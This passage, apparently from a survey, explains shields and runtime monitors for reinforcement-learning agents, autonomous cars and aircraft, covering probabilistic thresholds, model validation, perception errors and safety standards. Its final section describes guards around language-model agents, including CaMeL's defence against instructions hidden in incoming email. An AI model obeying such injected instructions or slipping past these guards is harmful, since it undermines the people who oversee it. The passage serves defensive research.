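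The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent takes the most dangerous actions everywhere else. It starts from the highest possible crash probability, here 0.271, and permits a risky choice only once the agent has brought this probability down to the bound. If the agent proposes the first risky choice, the shield blocks it. The safe choice reduces the highest possible probability to 0.19, so the shield permits the risky choice in the second step.

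In the example with two rooms, the optimistic shield fails to keep the probability of a crash within the bound. The crash in room 1 adds 0.5 to that probability, which is exactly the bound, and so does the crash in room 2. The shield permits both, so policy C crashes with certainty. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the actions it has permitted on the current run could be part of a safe policy. The pessimistic shield guarantees the bound, but in this example it permits only the harmless actions.

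A *saturated* shield guarantees the bound, and permitting any further policy would break it. One saturated shield for the two rooms permits the crash in room 1 only, and another permits it in room 2 only. Others split the risk, permitting a crash with probability up to *q* in room 1 and up to 1 − *q* in room 2. None is better than the others in every respect, so somebody has to decide which behaviour matters most. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof does not give a way to compute one.

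They instead build shields that approach saturation:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take a run and the agent's next choice from a log of its behaviour.
3. Calculate the highest crash probability that any agent could reach if the shield also permitted this choice.
4. Permit the choice if the result is within the bound. Otherwise, keep the shield as it is.
5. Continue with the next entry.

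The order of the log entries matters, because permitting a useless choice early in the log can use up the allowed risk needed to permit a valuable one later. The *online* version starts without a log and updates the shield after each episode. It must not update during an episode. If it did, the shield in the two-room example could permit the crash in whichever room the robot had reached, because it had not yet permitted one in the other room.

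The researchers tested the shields on a slippery corridor, two grids on which a drone delivers goods, and a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out. The table gives some of the results. Each cell contains the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The local shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a fixed amount.

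| Task, agent and bound | No shield | Classical | Local | Online | Offline (from a log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, greedy, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| Small drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Large drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |
| Corridor, random, 0.1 | 0.733 | 0, 12% | 0, 12% | 0.098, 15% | 0.100, 15% |

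The local shield often behaved either like no shield or like the classical one. On the large drone grid, however, it stayed within the bound and permitted more than the new shields did. A local threshold can therefore work well if it suits the task, but the method provides no way to tell in advance whether it will. Jansen and colleagues' relative threshold permitted no risk on any of these tasks, because each starts in a state from which the agent can avoid all danger, like the cart at (5, 0).

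The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the local one. The researchers built the offline shields from logs of a million steps, although 40,000 steps were usually enough to come close to the final result. Even the slowest online shield could evaluate about 700 choices per second, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes. The largest model had 87,000 states, and the researchers gave the shields the exact probabilities for all of them.

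### Setting up a shield with TempestPy

Most people who train agents work in Python. Until recently, the shield tool Tempest, which builds on the model checker Storm, ran from the command line and produced a lookup table that users had to connect to their training program themselves. In June 2026, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduced TempestPy, a Python library that makes the connection. Setting up a shield takes six steps:

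1. **Write the model.** The user describes the surroundings in PRISM's language, keeping only what matters for safety. If nobody knows how another agent chooses its actions, the user can model it as an opponent, which turns the MDP into a game.
2. **State the property.** For example, `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` asks for the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. TempestPy uses it to compute the risk of every action, once, before training.
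3. **Choose the threshold**, for example 0.05. Changing it later does not require a new computation of the risks.
4. **Write the translation function.** This function converts what the agent observes into a state of the model. If a cart measures its distance as 3.4 metres and the model has one-metre cells, the function could return *d* = 3. Rounding up would be dangerous, because the cart would seem to have more room than it has.
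5. **Add a wrapper.** This piece of code sits between the agent and its surroundings and applies the threshold at every step. TempestPy has one wrapper for pre-shields and one for post-shields.
6. **Decide on a fallback.** For a post-shield, the user chooses the replacement, such as braking or the safest available action. If no action meets the threshold, a pre-shield automatically permits the least risky ones.

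The threshold applies to each action separately, so the limits Heck and colleagues identified apply here too. With a threshold of 0.05, a run can still end badly more than 5% of the time.

The paper tests the library on two grids. On the first, the agent walks along a cliff above lava, and on some tiles it slips sideways with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent rarely fell and earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield, the agent also learned to reach the goal fairly reliably, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. On the second grid, an opponent patrols. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent. The agent without a shield never learned to do so, and the opponent kept catching it.

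A program wrote the PRISM models from each grid's definition, so the models were exact and needed no translation function. The results therefore provide little evidence about shields whose models people have to write, and the paper still describes writing such models as a formidable challenge. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. The developers plan to represent sets of states with formulas, as BDD-based model checkers do, and to generate models automatically for a robot simulator.

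### When nobody knows the probabilities

Engineers seldom have exact probabilities, but they can estimate them from data. Suppose that in 100 attempts the cart's brake fails ten times. The estimate is 0.1, but the true figure could be higher. With *N* attempts, a margin of

*η* = √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*N*)

on either side of the estimate contains the true probability with confidence 1 − *δ*. (Here *δ* is the permitted chance of error, not Jansen and colleagues' threshold.) This is the formula for the number of runs in statistical model checking, solved for the error. For 95% confidence and 100 attempts, the margin is 0.136, so the brake may fail up to 23.6% of the time. Braking at (1, 1) then has a worst-case risk of 0.236² ≈ 0.056. This exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the shield stops the cart from holding its speed at (2, 1). With 1,000 attempts and the same failure rate, the worst-case risk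 falls to about 0.02 and the shield permits the move. Better data thus make the shield less restrictive.

An MDP with such a range for each probability is an *interval MDP*. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a fixed set of recordings, for cases where more experiments would be too dangerous or expensive. Their shield blocks an action if its risk is too high under the worst probabilities within the ranges. They train a new policy on the same recordings. Where data are scarce, it can fall back on the policy that produced the recordings, but the shield blocks that policy's unsafe actions too.

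The shield guarantees with high confidence (90% in the experiments) that every action it permits has a true risk below the threshold. The proof assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe, and that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. The guarantee does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so it limits the risk of each action but not of a whole run.

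Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The largest task was a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and 118,000 states. In the maze, the worst 1% of the shielded policies did better on average than the policies learned without a shield, whatever the amount of data. In a task set on a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from few recordings avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. A fixed threshold was hard to choose. With more data, the ranges narrowed and the shield permitted more actions, which sometimes made the shielded version of the original policy worse.

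If the agent can experiment, the shield can improve during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a *robust* shield blocks the action and an *optimistic* one permits it. (This is optimism about the probabilities, not about the agent's other choices as in Heck and colleagues' shield.)

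A robust shield can stop the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. The method therefore lets the agent choose a random action in 5% of steps without consulting the shield. This improved the final policy on some tasks, but it means the shield does not guarantee safety during training. Only one of the three ways of estimating the probabilities gives a statistical guarantee from finite data. The researchers used a different one by default because it needs less data. All three become exact only if the agent tries every transition infinitely often.

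On a task where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding dangerous one, 40.1% of episodes without a shield ended in a violation. With the default shield, which looks 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and no episodes ended in a violation. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road again. On another task, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced violations from 47.1% of episodes to 1.5%, but it also reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2. Robust shields were not always the safest. In an aircraft simulation, the robust shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, because less familiar routes had wider ranges and so appeared more dangerous.

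In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for MDPs with uncertain probabilities. Their shield admits every safe policy, and every policy it admits is safe in the worst case. For shields learned from samples, the safety guarantee holds with high confidence. The impossibility proof covers shields that use only the current run and the agent's proposed choice. Here the agent probably provides more information, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. According to Heck and colleagues, an earlier method by Hamel-De le Court and others trains policies that account for their own safety budget. In the example with two rooms, such an agent could declare before the coin toss that it reserves all the permitted risk for room 1. A shield could then permit the crash in room 1 and block it in room 2 without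 interfering with policy A.

### When the agent cannot observe the state

All these shields need to know the current state, but a robot's sensors may not reveal it. A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) models this situation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), the shield uses the set of all states the robot could be in, called the *belief support*. After each action and observation, a program replaces this set with the states that the action could have led to and that fit the observation. This requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

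Suppose the cart, now with a reliable brake, has speed 1 and is either two or three cells from the wall. Accelerating to speed 2 is safe from (3, 1) but leads from (2, 1) to (0, 2), where a crash is unavoidable. The shield has to block acceleration while both states are possible. If the cart then detects a floor mark three cells from the wall, only (3, 1) remains possible and the shield can permit it to accelerate.

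Checking each state in the set separately is not enough. If a robot has to turn left in one possible state and right in another, it has a safe action in each state but no action that is safe in both. The safety game therefore has to use whole sets as its states. Because *n* states can form up to 2ⁿ sets, the cart's 24 states can form almost 17 million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields that limit the size of the sets.

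An agent that stays in the winning region never enters an unsafe state. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) adds that, under mild assumptions, the agent also reaches its goal with probability 1. To avoid unsafe states, the shield needs a model that includes every possible transition and observation, though the model may also include some that never occur. To guarantee that the agent reaches its goal, the model must include exactly the transitions that are possible, because the agent could otherwise wait for one that never occurs. Like classical shields, these shields block too much because the sets leave out probabilities. If a camera fails to detect a pedestrian once in a million pictures, an empty picture does not rule out a pedestrian, and the shield may have to keep the car stopped.

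## Judging what a proof or a shield guarantees

Suppose a manufacturer wants permission to use the cart on a factory floor and presents either a proof of G ¬*crash* or a shield that enforces this formula. Either one guarantees that the real cart never crashes, provided that every run of the cart is also a run of the model and the formula excludes everything people would call a crash.

The model checker or synthesis program does the mathematics, but it cannot establish either condition, because both concern things outside the model. Anyone judging the claim should therefore spend most of their time on the conditions. If the claim contains a probability, they should also check whether it limits the risk of each action or of a whole run, because no shield can keep every agent within a limit for the whole run without sometimes interfering with a safe agent.

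### Six assumptions

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | Effect of a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: the formula excludes every run that people consider a violation | Example runs that should pass or fail, checks for vacuity, review by people who know the machine | Keeps it |
| Environment: the model includes everything the machine and its surroundings can do | Measurements, recorded runs, checks during operation | Keeps it |
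| Perception: the machine's estimate of its state is correct, or wrong by no more than the model allows | Labelled sensor data from the conditions of use | Keeps it, and adds to it if the controller works directly from camera images |
| Timing: each output takes effect within the model's time step | Worst-case running times on the real computer | Adds the shield's own running time |
| Implementation: the code behaves like its model | Models extracted from the code, proofs about the compiled program, tests on the real hardware | Removes it for the controller, adds it for the shield |
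| Tool: the checker or synthesis program gives correct answers | A second tool, or a small independent program that checks the proof | Keeps it |

A shield helps most with the implementation, because nobody has to trust the controller any more. This matters a great deal if the controller is a neural network.

Faulty tools are probably the smallest worry. None of the errors that escaped Intel's proofs was caused by a faulty tool, and developers can reduce the risk further. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a verified program that rechecks proofs from the prover KeYmaera X, and VeriPhy, a tool that turns a verified model into an executable controller.

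If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, though the cart may still be safe. The consequences depend on the assumption. A wrong formula affects every run, and the shield enforces it as reliably as a correct one. A shield that acts one step late protects the cart in fewer states. If the surroundings do something the model excludes, the outcome depends on how much room the cart has left.

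### Checking the model while the machine runs

A program on the cart can compare each new measurement with what the model allows. Suppose the model contains no skids. If the cart brakes at (2, 1), it should end up at (2, 0). If the sensors report (1, 1) instead, the floor must be wet, but the cart still has room to stop if the next braking attempt works. If the cart brakes at (2, 2), it should end up at (1, 1), but a skid takes it to (0, 2). The program detects this skid too, but by then the crash is unavoidable.

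*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a way to derive such checks from a verified model. It uses differential dynamic logic, in which ⟨*α*⟩ *φ* means that *φ* holds after at least one run of the model *α*, while [*α*] *φ* means that it holds after every run.

1. The engineer proves that every run of the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex writes down the condition ⟨*α*⟩ (*x* = *x*⁺), where *x* starts at the old measurement and *x*⁺ is the new one. It means that the model can get from one to the other.
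3. A prover converts this condition into plain arithmetic on the measured values, before the machine ever runs.
4. During operation, the machine inserts its measurements. If the arithmetic holds, the model can reach the new state, so the safety proof covers it. If not, a fallback controller takes over.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of the RSS driving rules, describes this as finishing the proof at run time. The monitors do the same job as the decision module in the Simplex architecture. But according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), they also check the machine's physical behaviour and come with a proof that they are correct.

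For example, suppose a cart is moving at 3 m/s and its model assumes that braking decelerates it at 0.8 to 1.2 m/s². After a tenth of a second of braking, its speed must be between 2.88 and 2.92 m/s, so a reading of 2.97 m/s violates the model.

Sensor error makes this harder. If each reading can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, the cart may have slowed by as much as 0.13 m/s, so the monitor cannot rule out a working brake. After one second, the model requires a drop of at least 0.8 m/s. A slipping cart that has lost only 0.3 m/s violates that requirement even allowing for the error, but by then it has travelled almost three metres. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensor error and to actuators that do not do exactly what the controller commands. A monitor that cannot measure a value has to infer it from how other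 values change over time.

The theorem also establishes when a fallback restores safety. A wrong command is harmless if the fallback replaces it before it reaches the motors. But sensors register a physical deviation only after it has happened, and the theorem guarantees recovery only if the fallback acts from the moment the deviation begins. In practice, the machine therefore needs some safety margin.

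### The Autoware study

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied the same idea by hand to Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars. Ishii studied the component that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. The path is a list of waypoints, each with a position and a speed.

Autoware's controller uses trigonometry, filters and past values, which make proofs difficult. Ishii replaced it with a model that may choose any path curvature *k* and acceleration *a* within certain conditions. Seen from a car moving at speed *v*, a waypoint *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the left moves according to

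*x*′ = *v*(*ky* − 1), *y*′ = −*vkx*, *v*′ = *a*

The conditions require the chosen arc to pass within a tolerance *ε* of the waypoint and to leave enough distance to reach the right speed, which has its own tolerance.

Ishii proved two properties in KeYmaera X. The safety property is that the car always stays within the tolerance of a suitable arc and has the right speed whenever it is close to the waypoint. The liveness property is that, while the car is moving and the waypoint lies ahead, some choice of accelerations takes it there at the right speed.

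Ishii then tested whether the real controller stays within the model by running it on 163 routes through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using a simple simulator and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. A script started at every 50th recorded step, traced the car's path towards its current waypoint, and checked the model's conditions along the way. This gave up to 2,817 stretches of driving in the simple simulator and 2,054 in AWSIM. The table shows the results for tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s.

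| Stretches of driving | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions held, car reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions held, car missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions failed, car reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions failed, car missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Car started outside the model's conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The model fitted the controller best with position tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 metres and a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s, so Ishii gives these as the controller's accuracy. With a position tolerance of 0.05 metres, the shares in the first row fell to 63.9% and 43.7%.

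No car missed its waypoint while the conditions held, at any of the 42 combinations of tolerances. This is encouraging, but it doesn't follow from the proof. The liveness property guarantees only that some choice of accelerations reaches the waypoint, and Autoware might have made a different one. When the conditions failed along the way, the car missed the waypoint more than four times out of five, so a violation is a useful warning.

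About a tenth of the stretches began outside the model, where the proof guarantees nothing. The simple simulator uses the same kind of simplified equations of motion as the proof, so its results provide little evidence about real tyres and roads. The fit was worse in AWSIM, a more realistic simulator, and 19 routes there produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Neither property concerns collisions. The script checked the recordings afterwards and could not intervene, although Ishii considers it fast enough to run in the car.

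### When the machine misreads its state

Suppose the cart is at (2, 2), but its sensor reports a distance of three cells. At (3, 2), holding speed 2 is safe, so the shield permits it. The cart rolls to (0, 2), where it can no longer avoid the wall. The shield correctly enforced the rule, but for a state the cart wasn't in. A ModelPlex monitor may not detect the error either, if the wrong reading is consistent with the previous one.

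Assumptions about perception are the hardest to support, because nobody can write down which camera images a street can produce or how a neural network will interpret each one. The proof for the simplified Bosch and Cariad planner avoids the problem by assuming perfect sensors. Researchers have recently tried to measure perception errors and include them in the guarantee.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed an emergency brake that works only when the object detector YOLO11 recognises an obstacle. They collected 181,000 images in the driving simulator CARLA and estimated the chance of detection for each range of distances. They turned each estimate into an interval, then widened it because detection also varies within a range. From these intervals, they used the model checker PRISM to calculate the lowest and highest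 probability of stopping in time.

The brake performed poorly, and the car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs that started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The calculated interval contained the measured probability for every width of distance range that Cleaveland and colleagues tried, while an earlier method that used single estimates never did. However, the interval was very wide when the distance ranges were wide. The only obstacle was a red Toyota Prius, so the result does not extend to pedestrians.

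In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), a neural network estimates from each picture how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and which way it points. *Conformal prediction* uses a set of labelled pictures to turn each estimate into a list of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state on the list. A longer list makes failures rarer but also makes the aircraft more likely to get *stuck*, with no permitted action.

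The 99% applies to pictures sampled in the same way as the labelled ones. A shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which pictures it sees. Scarbro and colleagues leave a proof that covers this effect to future work.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid the problem by estimating the network's errors separately for each true state, which do not depend on how often the aircraft visits it. Their shield keeps a range for the probability of each state and updates it after every picture. In their worked example, state 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the new probability of state 1 is

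0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and in the best case it is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires 60% certainty, it blocks the action.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. If every permitted action is safe with probability at least *β*, and a safe action keeps the machine in the safe region with probability at least *γ*, then the machine stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (*βγ*)ᴴ. Even with *β* = 0.95 and *γ* = 1, this lower bound is 36% for 20 steps and less than 1% for 100. The guarantee also depends on the estimated error ranges being correct, and the engineer chooses the confidence level for those ranges.

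In simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps with the new shield, the aircraft left the safe region in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%. With a simpler shield that used single estimates of the errors, it left the safe region in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. A shield based on sets of possible states without probabilities, like those at the end of the previous section, blocked almost every run from the start. With the camera data from the conformal study, the conformal shield could reduce failures to 12.5%, but 85.5% of runs then got stuck, so almost none finished. With the new shield, 32% of runs failed and 46% got stuck.

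The exact set of possible beliefs would be too complicated to compute, so Scarbro and Mangal's shield uses a larger set that is easier to describe. Using the larger set is sound, but it was still too slow for two of their four test problems, one of which had 344 states.

All these measurements lose their value if conditions change. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) collect new data where the machine will work and calculate how likely the old model is to still fit. The guarantee then consists of a probability of safe behaviour within the model and a confidence that the model applies.

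Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint. In four unchanged environments, the confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a systematic error in the estimated position, it was zero, and the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller shifts, for which an engineer would most need the answer, because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. They also used the median confidence over all states, so a few badly modelled states would not show up in it.

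### Driven miles

Driving a car on real roads and counting its accidents requires no model, and it tests perception, timing and code together. But fatal accidents are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far a self-driving car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety.

American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If a self-driving car has the same rate *r*, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when

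*n* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 275 million miles

An autonomous car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the car's fatality rate to within 20% would take nearly 9 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale.

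A company can collect these miles after release, though. Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. In June it reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that would take its total past 275 million over the summer. Crashes that cause serious injuries are more common than fatal ones, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 50 predicted by its benchmark for human drivers. Waymo chose the benchmark itself, but outside researchers also found a large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

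This is stronger evidence about everyday safety than any proof in the automotive studies described so far, but it applies only to the cities, weather and software in which the cars drove those miles. After an update, somebody has to argue that the old miles are still relevant, whereas a model checker can repeat its search overnight. Miles are also weak evidence about rare sequences of events, such as the one behind the Remote Agent's deadlock. A regulator should want both kinds of evidence, with the proofs concentrated on faults too rare to show up on the road.

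### What the standards require

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver could control it. Higher ratings call for stricter methods. For software rated C or D, the two highest ratings, the standard recommends formal verification but does not require it.

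A self-driving car can also cause an accident when nothing is broken, for example because low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers such cases, along with foreseeable misuse. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they find, and argue that the risk from situations they haven't found is acceptably low. Of the assumptions in the table, the standard mostly concerns those about perception and the environment.

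DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the main aircraft software standard, DO-178C, is the most specific of the three about proofs. A manufacturer may replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if it shows that the method is sound, meaning that the method never confirms a property that could be false. The manufacturer must also justify every assumption in the analysis. It must still run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about a program does not cover the hardware that runs it.

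### General AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this kind of guarantee to much more general AI. The programme has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

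They mainly argue that tests cannot rule out rare or deliberately hidden behaviour in a very capable system. A proof can rule out such behaviour within its model, and a small program can check the proof even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it. They also expect AI to do much of the modelling.

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that the threats people worry about most are the hardest to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a model of human biology far beyond anything available. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the world's current state that nobody can make. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve the situation in time.

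His last point looks weaker now that systems such as Specula write useful formal models of programs within hours. But a model of biology or a city has no code to test it against. The objection about modelling therefore still applies to the most ambitious version of the programme, though much less to a chip, a protocol or a robot in a fenced area.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, accepts that shields usually assume an accurate model and that this assumption fails in open-ended settings. The paper proposes that agents learn their own models and track how far each part can be trusted. In its example, a delivery robot discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. The learned model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore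 mark the route as uncertified until there is enough data. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. The difficult part of the proposal is estimating the model's error in places the agent has hardly visited.

Other researchers have put rule-enforcing components around language-model agents that send emails, run code and use websites, without a full model of the agents' surroundings. In AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before the agent runs a command that deletes files, the component can stop it or ask the user. In the researchers' tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules for a self-driving car, they prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios.

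CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives a stronger guarantee about a narrower danger. A language model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any untrusted text, such as incoming mail, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the program. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that would send it somewhere forbidden. CaMeL doesn't help if the model misunderstands the request and writes the wrong program. In a standard test, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without the protection.

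These components resemble Schneider's security monitors more than shields. They can guarantee that no forbidden action passes through the interface they control, but a rule against deleting a file does not stop an agent from overwriting it with an empty one. Without a model of what happens next, they also cannot compute a winning region. This is less serious for an office assistant than for a cart, because the assistant's component can usually block an action and wait.

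Pro2Guard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, tries to restore the ability to look ahead. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent and intervenes when the probability of reaching an unsafe state becomes too high. This again requires an assumption about the environment, namely that the recordings include the kinds of situation the agent will meet.
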